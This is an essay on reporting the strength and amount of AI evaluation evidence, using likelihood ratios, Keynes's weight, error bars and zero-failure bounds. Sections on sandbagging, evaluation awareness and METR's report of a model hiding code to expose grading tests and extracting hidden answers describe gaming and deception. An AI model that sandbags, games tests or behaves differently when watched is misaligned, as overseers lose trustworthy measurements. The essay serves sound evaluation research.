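# Communicating the Strength of Evaluation Evidence Separately from Its Direction

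## What direction, strength and amount of evidence mean

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it tends to behave. The company that built the system writes many of the reports on these tests, and government institutes and outside testing organisations write others. Executives read them before deciding on a release, and regulators, customers and other researchers read them too. Many of the tests concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help. Developers often tie those tests to a capability threshold, a level of ability, named in advance, at which they promise stronger safeguards or a pause. Most readers therefore take away from a long report only whether the model reaches the threshold.

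Imagine two such reports on different models that both end with the sentence "The model does not reach our threshold for unaided network attacks." For the first, one engineer gave the model twenty tasks, with a single attempt at each and none of the software tools an attacker would have, and it failed them. For the second, three teams ran forty tests over six weeks. They gave the model tools, repeated attempts and extra training on similar tasks, and it still failed. They also confirmed that another model, which has the ability, passes the same tests.

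The closing sentence doesn't let a decision-maker distinguish these cases, even though one more afternoon of testing might well overturn the first conclusion and would hardly affect the second. It also doesn't show how much of each conclusion comes from the tests and how much from what the authors already believed. The evidence in both reports has the same direction, since it points towards the claim that the model lacks the ability. It differs in strength, which is how far it favours that claim over its negation, and in amount, which is how much relevant evidence there is, whichever way it points. Strength has a well-established measure, but there are several rival measures of amount and a long-running disagreement about whether to treat it as a separate quantity.

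### Likelihood ratios and decibans

To measure strength, take a claim H and a piece of evidence E. Ask how probable E would be if H were true, and how probable it would be if H were false. The likelihood ratio is the one divided by the other:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The upright bar means "given". A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1, the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it does not change the claim's probability.

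The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), considers a die that may be fair, showing a six one time in six, or loaded, showing a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded as if it is fair, so each six has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the claim that the die is loaded. Any result other than a six has a probability of 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, giving a ratio of 4/5, which is slight evidence that the die is fair.

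Ratios from successive throws multiply, and long products are hard to follow by eye. Good therefore takes the logarithm, which turns multiplying into adding. In the unit he uses, the deciban, the measure is

W = 10 log₁₀ LR

A six on this die is worth about +3 decibans and any other face about −1. The sign gives the direction of the evidence and the size gives its strength. Good calls W the "weight of evidence", a phrase other writers use for something different.

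The deciban comes from wartime codebreaking. Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing named the unit after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Ten decibans make a ban, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. One deciban is a ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought that this, or perhaps half of it, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive. His estimate gives a useful sense of scale, though it comes from his experience with the unit rather than from an experiment.

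Good's argument for the formula starts from two requirements. The weight that evidence lends to a claim should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false (in a trial, given guilt and given innocence). The final probability of the claim should depend only on that weight and the claim's initial probability. It follows that weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, that function has to be a logarithm, whatever the unit. The number of percentage points by which a claim's probability rises is a poor measure of strength, because equal rises can require very different evidence. In Good's counterexample, moving from 1/2 to 3/4 and moving from 3/4 to certainty are both rises of 1/4, but the first requires a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second requires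 proof.

Many claims cover a range of possibilities ("the success rate is above one half"). P(E | H) is then an average over the range, which requires a judgement about how plausible each part of it is. Good called the ratio in this general case the Bayes factor, and statisticians who reject such judgements also reject the number. Strength describes the result obtained, not the test as designed. Turing worked out the case where weights follow a bell curve. If such a test yields an average of 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a ratio of 40, there is still one chance in six that it yields less than 4 decibans, a ratio of about 2½, and about one chance in 740 that it yields a ratio of more than 100 in favour of the wrong answer.

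### Why strong evidence and a probable claim are different things

The likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the claim is true. For that one also needs to know how probable the claim was beforehand, and Bayes' rule connects the two. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so that a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

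Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we add the weight in decibans to the initial log-odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of this form, recommends it mainly for understanding the notion of strength better. The table applies the rule to three starting points.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Claim starts at 5% | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
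| 1/10 | −10 | 0.5% | 9% | 47% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 6% | 56% | 92% |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 34% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 20 | 84% | 99% | 99.9% |

A claim's probability depends on how probable it was beforehand as well as on the strength of the new evidence. Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by ten, which raises a claim from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent, but raises a claim at 1 per cent to only about 9 per cent. One deciban, which a person would barely notice, raises a claim from 90 per cent to about 92 per cent.

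Invented numbers for the two reports show the practical case for stating strength on its own. The engineer behind the first report thought from the start that the odds were 20 to 1 that his model lacked the ability. If his test has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, his final odds are 25 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. The three teams behind the second report were worried and put the initial odds at 1 to 4. If their forty tests together have a likelihood ratio of 100, their final odds are also 25 to 1. A reader who shares the teams' worry but accepts the engineer's probability ends at 96 per cent. If she instead applies his likelihood ratio to her own initial odds, she ends at odds of 5 to 16, a probability of 24 per cent. Good says in reply to a critic that weights of evidence have the merit of not depending on the initial probability of the claim, so people who begin far apart can still use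 the same figure.

Readers also confuse the strength of evidence with the size of the risk. The evidence for a minor flaw in a model may be very strong, and the evidence for a catastrophic one very weak. In Good's scheme, the decision-maker accounts for harm later, by combining a utility with the final odds. Calling a finding "serious" can mean that the harm is large or that the evidence is strong. If the sentence doesn't make clear which is meant, readers may mistake a frightening possibility for a well-supported one, or assume that a dull topic is settled.

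How certain evaluators feel is separate from the direction, strength and amount of their evidence. Their certainty may reflect the evidence, but it also depends on their temperament, their familiarity with the model, and the effort they have put in. Readers can't inspect that feeling, but they can sometimes check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. An evaluator is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims to which he gives 80 per cent turn out to be true. Checking this requires many claims whose truth eventually becomes known, and there are often too few of these about dangerous abilities. Calibration also doesn't measure the strength of evidence. If one model in ten has some ability, an evaluator who runs no tests and gives every model a 10 per cent chance of having it will be perfectly calibrated, even though his evidence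 is worth 0 decibans.

### Amount: Keynes's sense of "weight"

In the earlier die example, three sixes in ten throws give a little over 2 decibans in favour of loading, and twenty-five sixes in a hundred throws give a little under 3. The two records are nearly equal in strength because many throws for and against loading cancel out in the longer one. Most people would still feel that the longer record is better in some way.

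In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) observed that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always gives it a more substantial basis. He called the extent of this basis the "weight" of the argument. In his metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. Keynes held that the argument for a claim and the argument for its contradictory always have the same weight, so weight has no direction. He illustrated the difference between weight and probability with two urns. The person drawing knows that the first holds equal numbers of black and white balls, but doesn't know the proportion in the second, where each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn.

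Keynes kept this distinction in his economics. In *The General Theory* he warned against attaching great weight to matters that are "very uncertain". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts his footnote to the warning, which explains that he did not mean "very improbable" and refers the reader to the chapter on weight.

The amount of evidence behind a probability affects how much new results change it. Suppose a model attempts the same task repeatedly with a fixed but unknown success rate, and that before the first attempt every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible (statisticians call this a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 6/12, or 0.50, after five successes in ten attempts, and 501/1002, also 0.50, after five hundred in a thousand. If the model then succeeds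 ten more times in a row, the first estimate rises to 16/22, about 0.73, and the second to 511/1012, about 0.505.

Philosophers call this kind of stability the resilience of a probability, meaning how little the probability moves when further evidence arrives. The two estimates of 0.50 differ greatly in resilience, but a reader who sees only "0.50" cannot tell how resilient either one is.

How amount relates to strength depends on the claim, so it makes little sense to call evidence strong without naming the claim. Five successes in ten attempts and five hundred in a thousand are each exactly as probable if the success rate is above one half as if it is not, so both results are worth 0 decibans for the claim that it is. For the claim that the rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55, five in ten is worth about 5 decibans, while five hundred in a thousand is worth about 38, which is overwhelming evidence.

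Keynes argued that the amount of evidence is not the same as precision, so a margin of error cannot stand in for it. More evidence usually narrows the range of plausible values, he wrote, but not always. In his example, a quantity may have any of five values, from 5 to 9, with 5 the most probable. If further evidence rules out 6 and 7, the investigator knows more than before, but the likely distance between the true value and the best guess has grown.

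In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, the philosopher James Joyce (2005) distinguishes the balance, weight and specificity of evidence. Balance is how decisively the evidence counts for or against a claim, and the probability itself reflects it. Weight, in Keynes's sense, is the gross amount of relevant data, and it tends to show in the resilience of the probability. Specificity, which Joyce adds, is how well the data discriminate between the claim and its alternatives. Even plentiful data may be unspecific and fit a wide range of probabilities, and Joyce thinks an honest reasoner should then keep the whole range rather than pick one probability from it.

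*Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) gives an example that shows why the extra notion is useful. An urn holds 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so the probability of drawing a blue ticket is 0.1. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. You have gained relevant information but now know less precisely what to expect. Following the philosophers Jochen Runde and Brian Weatherson, Peden concludes that Keynes was wrong to assume that new evidence always adds weight. He favours a measure proposed by Henry Kyburg, in which probabilities are intervals and weight is 1 minus the width of the interval. In the urn example, weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Using Joyce's vocabulary, we can keep Keynes's assumption and say that the amount of evidence rose while its specificity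 fell. That description seems more informative, because an evaluator who finds two good tests in conflict needs to report both that there are more data than before and that the data now support a less precise conclusion.

### Good's objection, and a reply

Good dismissed Keynes's notion when the philosopher T. Seidenfeld raised it at the meeting where Good presented his survey. Seidenfeld suggested that Keynes had been looking for a way to tell when an investigator has enough evidence to stop. Good replied that putting favourable and unfavourable weights into one scale is like weighing "the documents on which they are printed", and called the result "a crummy concept" in comparison with his own. He said that in ordinary English the weight of the evidence favours one side or the other, which Keynes's quantity cannot do. For anyone who needed a number, he suggested calculating the weight of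 each piece of evidence in his own sense, dropping the minus signs, and adding the results. Amount would then be the gross total of the same weights whose net total gives strength, so it would not need a separate concept.

Good's recipe works as hoped on the dice. The ten throws come to about 16 decibans gross and the hundred throws to about 148, although the net figures are almost equal. But the gross figure depends on how you divide the evidence. If you treat the hundred throws as a single piece, 148 shrinks to less than 3. Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence", which Peden discusses, is an extreme case. You know nothing about a coin and give the next toss a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. Then you receive a report of 3,000 tosses, of which exactly 1,500 were heads. The probability for the next toss is still 0.5. As a single piece of evidence about that toss, the report has a likelihood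 ratio of 1, so Good's recipe counts it as nothing, even though it is excellent information about the coin.

A defender of Good has a stronger argument than the recipe. The report is weak evidence about the next toss but very strong evidence about the coin's long-run rate, for which its weight in Good's own sense is enormous. Someone who writes down a full probability curve over all the possible rates has already recorded everything that "amount" was supposed to add, because the curve is broad after ten tosses and very narrow after 3,000. That answer looks correct for someone who keeps the whole curve. But evaluators seldom publish it. They publish one probability, or one sentence about a threshold, which leaves out the curve's breadth. Amount is worth reporting separately to make up for that loss, even if, in principle, it measures nothing beyond probabilities of the right kind. Whether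 a decision-maker should then choose differently on ten attempts than on a thousand is a harder question, and Keynes himself was not sure that his theory had "much practical significance".

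## How much a single evaluation result can show

To turn an AI model's test score into a likelihood ratio for the claim "the model lacks capability X", an evaluator needs to know how probable that score is for a model without the capability and how probable it is for a model with it. Chance adds further doubt, because a different set of questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Evaluators have good statistical tools for measuring chance variation but much poorer ones for estimating the two probabilities, which usually matter more.

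### A worked example

Suppose the evaluators have fixed in advance which scores count as low. Models that lack X score low 95 times in 100, and they score high the other five times through lucky guesses or faulty marking. Models that have X score low only 10 times in 100. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in favour of the claim that the model lacks X.

Now suppose the team puts little work into elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It allows one attempt at each task, with a generic prompt and no tools. Models that lack X still score low 95 times in 100, but models that have X now score low 60 times in 100. The ratio for a low score drops to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The same low score is still evidence that the model lacks X, but much weaker evidence than before.

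The same figures give the ratio for a high score, since every score is either low or high.

| Elicitation | Score | Probability if the model lacks X | Probability if it has X | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | "Lacks X", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | +9.8 | 90% |
| Good | High | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1/18 | −12.6 | 5% |
| Poor | Low | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | +2.0 | 61% |
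| Poor | High | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1/8 | −9.0 | 11% |

With poor elicitation, a high score still provides 9 decibans of evidence, while a low score provides 2. A model that succeeds despite a bad setup very probably has the ability, but a model that fails may have failed because of the setup. The strength of evidence is therefore a property of each result rather than of the test as a whole.

Sorting scores into low and high also loses information. Suppose a model with X solves half of all such tasks and a model without it solves a tenth. Out of ten independent tasks, no successes give a likelihood ratio of about 357 in favour of the claim that the model lacks X, and two successes give 4.4. Three successes give about 0.5, which is slight evidence that the model has X. The ratio also depends on the number of tasks. Four successes in twenty is the same 20 per cent as two in ten, but gives a ratio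 of 19.

### Where the two probabilities come from

Evaluators can measure the second probability, at least roughly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends running the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to see how often the procedure brings the capability out. Kaur, who works at a company laboratory, finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Estimating the first probability requires models known to lack the capability, and Kaur concedes that this rate is harder to estimate.

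Judging how strongly a result supports a conclusion about safety requires knowing how often that result occurs with both safe and unsafe models. In one of Kaur's examples, red-teamers (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they fail against a new model, that failure is 9 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If they instead succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, the failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Their success rate against unsafe models is 90 per cent in both cases, so a reader given only that figure can't tell which case applies. Kaur invented these numbers as an illustration, and measured values for real procedures are scarce.

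Task difficulty affects both probabilities. Nearly every model scores low on tasks that are too hard and high on tasks that are too easy, so in either case the usual result has a ratio close to 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test that had become too easy. Anthropic had set thresholds on benchmark tasks so that a score below them would rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds, so the tests can no longer easily rule out that level of skill, though the scores don't show that the model has it. Anthropic still concluded that the skill was absent, but mainly from qualitative impressions of the model's work on long tasks and a survey of its staff.

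Elicitation mostly affects the second probability, as in the worked example. Refusals are a common elicitation problem. On three tasks related to weapons of mass destruction, later versions of Opus 4.6 from the same training run scored worse than earlier ones because they often refused to answer. A version without the safety training did not refuse and scored highly. An evaluator who tested only the refusing versions would have recorded low scores for an ability that the model had.

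Efforts to elicit a model's abilities can also inflate its score. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Prompts tuned on the same tasks used for reporting may fit those tasks and little else, so a model that lacks the general ability is more likely to score high.

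Contamination has a similar effect. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. Suppose this raises the probability of a high score for a model that lacks X from 0.05 to 0.40, with good elicitation otherwise. The ratio for a high score moves from 1/18 to about 1/2, so nearly decisive evidence becomes weak. The ratio for a low score only falls from 9.5 to 6. Contamination therefore mainly weakens the evidence from high scores, while poor elicitation mainly weakens the evidence from low ones. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

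The ratio also depends on how close the tasks are to the threat named in the claim. For example, a written virology exam might be used to test the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen in a laboratory. A model that fails questions any competent helper could answer very probably can't help, so failure is strong evidence for the claim. A pass is much weaker evidence against it, because plenty of models might know the textbook material and still be unable to help a novice work out why a cell culture keeps dying.

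The possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, limits how strongly a low score can show that a model lacks a capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one in five chance that a model with the capability would hide it in this test. The probability of a low score from such a model is then at least 0.20, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the model lacking the capability cannot exceed 5. Only evidence about sandbagging can raise that limit, so adding more tasks doesn't help.

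Anthropic looked for such evidence in Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model grade them for refusals and deliberate errors. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses for the flagged transcripts, and the company found no explicit sandbagging. Its staff also searched around 200 tasks for scores that fell during training, and found eight. They had explanations for six and judged the other two to be harmless variation without fully understanding them. Anthropic accepts that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging, which the model never puts into words. The check is mainly useful for detecting clumsy sandbagging, so it should reduce an evaluator's one-in-five estimate, though probably not to zero.

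### When the model knows it is being tested

Sandbagging requires a model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is an even bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of ability. If a model that behaves well only under observation can reliably spot a test, it will do as well as a model that always behaves well, so good behaviour on the test has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

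It is hard to measure how often models recognise that they are being evaluated, because they may not mention it. The UK's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found none. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, against about 11 per cent for each of two earlier models. Yet it was better than they were at recognising tests. When the Institute showed the models pairs of conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 and 62 per cent for the earlier models. The rate of mentions alone would have suggested that evaluation awareness was fading.

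Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, had access to two early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. The summary it co-wrote for the system card ends by stating that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

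Apollo in effect asked readers to treat its result as having a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is arguably slightly higher, since the testing presumably gave some evidence against the model being so crudely misaligned that it misbehaves even when it knows someone is watching. But the request seems right for a public document, because readers could take "found no egregious misalignment" as a pass, and Apollo's last sentence prevents that reading. The UK Institute took the more usual approach of stating its finding and then listing limitations, including that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, or might wait until it was confident of not being caught. The list is candid, but readers have to work out for themselves how strong the evidence is given those limitations.

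To estimate the effect of evaluation awareness, Anthropic researchers identified four patterns of internal activity that distinguish test situations from real ones, suppressed them, and reran the behavioural tests. Suppressing one of the patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in staged scenarios where the model could attempt blackmail or sabotage research. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, which is some evidence against sandbagging on those questions.

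These results suggest that the ordinary tests somewhat understate the model's willingness to help with misuse, though Anthropic says that suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real request. The suppression was also incomplete, since signs of unspoken awareness in the blackmail scenario fell substantially but remained fairly common.

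### Sampling error

Chance enters because a test uses only some of the questions that it could have used. Much of the current advice on this goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the average score on such a draw and the average over the whole pool. For *n* independent questions marked right or wrong, with a share *s* correct, it is

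SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals should contain the true value.

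The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which account for this dependence. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error for one Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a threefold difference means the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

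Likelihood ratios have the same problem. In the earlier example, four successes in twenty tasks gave a ratio of 19 and two in ten gave 4.4. If the second ten tasks are only rewordings of the first ten, the ratio for all twenty stays close to 4.4. The problem can also go unnoticed in human testing. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

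Asking a model the same questions repeatedly averages out its inconsistency on each question, but not the luck of which questions the test contains. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

Miller's interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. But tests of advanced or dangerous abilities are expensive to build and often have only tens of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test results from models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong,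 the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval from the uniform prior. Their disagreement with Miller is narrower than their title suggests, since he had recommended the theorem for tests with many questions.

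*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. An interval for generalised accuracy is wider than one for benchmark accuracy because it has to allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim such as "the model lacks capability X" covers more than the questions in the test, so it needs the wider interval.

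Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a kind of regression, the generalised linear mixed model, that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. They applied it to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required more assumptions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the analysis also showed that the difficulty labels question-writers gave to a set of hard science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. Evaluators who guess how often a capable model would fail their tasks may misjudge difficulty in the same way.

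### No failures in a hundred runs

Often the best result an evaluator can hope for is that the harmful event never happens. Suppose a model completes 100 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. A rate of 1 per cent would produce such a record 37 per cent of the time, so the record can't rule that rate out. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

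(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

Zero failures in 100 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses. After *N* runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/*N*), where δ is the chance of error that the evaluator accepts. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained control systems, uses this formula to show that about 45 clean runs are enough to put the rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three. For a clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, the full formula gives a 95 per cent bound of 0.57 per cent, or one in 174.

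The strength of the evidence for a claim depends on the alternative it is compared with, so the bound does not measure strength. For the claim that the model fails once in a thousand runs, the 100 clean runs give a likelihood ratio of 19 in the claim's favor if the alternative is three failures in a hundred, but only 2.5 if the alternative is one in a hundred.

A clean result is much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, 520 clean prompts favour the lower one by a likelihood ratio of about 14. If it is 0.1 per cent, the ratio is only 1.3, barely more than a deciban. To reach a ratio of 10, an evaluator would need 458 clean prompts at 1 per cent, 4,602 at 0.1 per cent, and about 46,000 at 0.01 per cent. Catastrophic misuse may well be rarer than that, and Kaur argues that below some rate developers should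 stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also claims that for more common harms, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is easy to misread because both results can favour the same hypothesis. If the worse hypothesis is a 1 per cent harm rate, it predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the better hypothesis, as seeing none does. By Kaur's formula, the two results favour different hypotheses, with the clean record the stronger evidence, only when the worse rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

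### Why a narrow interval can still mislead

These intervals all measure how much the result might have changed with a different draw of similar questions under the same conditions. They don't measure validity, which is whether the test measures the ability or behaviour that the claim is about. Evaluators can make an interval as narrow as they like by adding questions, but this won't fix a problem that affects every question, such as a missing tool.

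In the worked example, extra questions would strengthen the evidence very little. With poor elicitation, a model that had X scored low with probability 0.60. That figure could come from a 56 per cent chance that the setup suppresses the ability altogether, and a 10 per cent chance of a low score from bad luck when it doesn't. A very long test would remove nearly all of the bad luck, but models with X would still score low 56 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The short test already gave 1.6. Fixing the setup and keeping the short test would have given 9.5.

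Kaur makes a similar argument about inferring behaviour in actual use from a test. Suppose harmful behaviour occurs only on a certain kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up most of what users send. A clean test record then puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use, however many prompts the test includes. To infer that rate from the test, an evaluator has to assume that the test requests and users' requests are alike in the ways that affect harmful behaviour.

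Kaur checked this assumption by comparing two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use but, as Kaur acknowledges, not how much they differ from the requests of determined attackers. For the gravest risks, the comparison with attackers' requests is the one that matters, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use for it.

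### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that illustrates the difference. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

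GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the attempts that involved cheating.

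| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and both higher estimates lie outside the interval around the lowest. That interval accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule. Each rule also has a problem. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, much as poor elicitation does. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

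METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best already available. METR's own test therefore contributed little to the conclusion, and a reader who distrusts the trend or the developer's scores can't rely on the 11.3 hours as independent support for that conclusion.

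## Combining several results into one judgement

Most judgements about a model's abilities rest on more than one result. If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an evaluator runs three tests, each with a 0.9 probability of a low score if the model lacks a capability and a 0.1 probability if the model has it. One low score has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the claim that the model lacks the capability, and three low scores have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. An evaluator who gave the claim a 50 per cent probability before the tests would give it 99.9 per cent after three low scores.

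Multiplying is correct if the three tests are independent among models that have the capability and also among models that lack it, meaning that within each group a low score on one test makes a low score on the next no more probable. Scores across all models will still tend to go together because the tests reflect the same ability, but this doesn't make multiplying incorrect.

### A flaw that every test shares

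Tests of a single model seldom meet that condition. Usually one team runs them all, with the same prompts, tools and limit on attempts, and often with the same marking software. A model that refuses dangerous-sounding requests will probably refuse in every test, and one that sandbags in the first test may well sandbag in the rest. A flaw in the shared setup, refusals or sandbagging can each make a model that has the capability score low on every test.

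Now add to the example a 10 per cent chance of one shared flaw that makes every test read low, whatever the truth. The probability of three low scores becomes

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.756 if the model lacks the capability
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.101 if the model has it

The ratio is about 7.5 instead of 729, and the evaluator who started at 50 per cent finishes at 88 per cent.

| Low scores, with no high ones | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
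|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 81 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 729 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 4.1 |

More tests of the same kind can't raise the ratio above 10. Because of the flaw, a model with the capability has at least a 10 per cent chance of scoring low on every test, and a model without the capability has at most a 100 per cent chance of doing so. The possibility of sandbagging limited the strength of a single low score in the same way.

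The ratio falls after the second test. Even a model without the capability should get a high score by luck one time in ten, so a long run of low scores starts to suggest that the test is broken. Three low scores and one high score have a ratio of 81, which makes them much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than four low scores are. This happens because the flaw in the example affects every test, so one high score rules it out. Real flaws rarely affect every test, but evaluators should still be wary of results that are more uniform than their tests should produce.

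The evaluator can get stronger evidence by addressing the shared flaw. If a positive control, a model known to have the capability, passes the tests, the chance of a shared flaw might fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The ratio for three low scores would then rise from 7.5 to about 67. Without the control, a fourth low score from a test that doesn't share the flaw would also raise the ratio to about 67, by multiplying 7.5 by 9.

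### Safety cases and Assurance 2.0

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to combine very different kinds of evidence. One of their tools is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as security. AI developers and regulators are now considering safety cases for advanced models.

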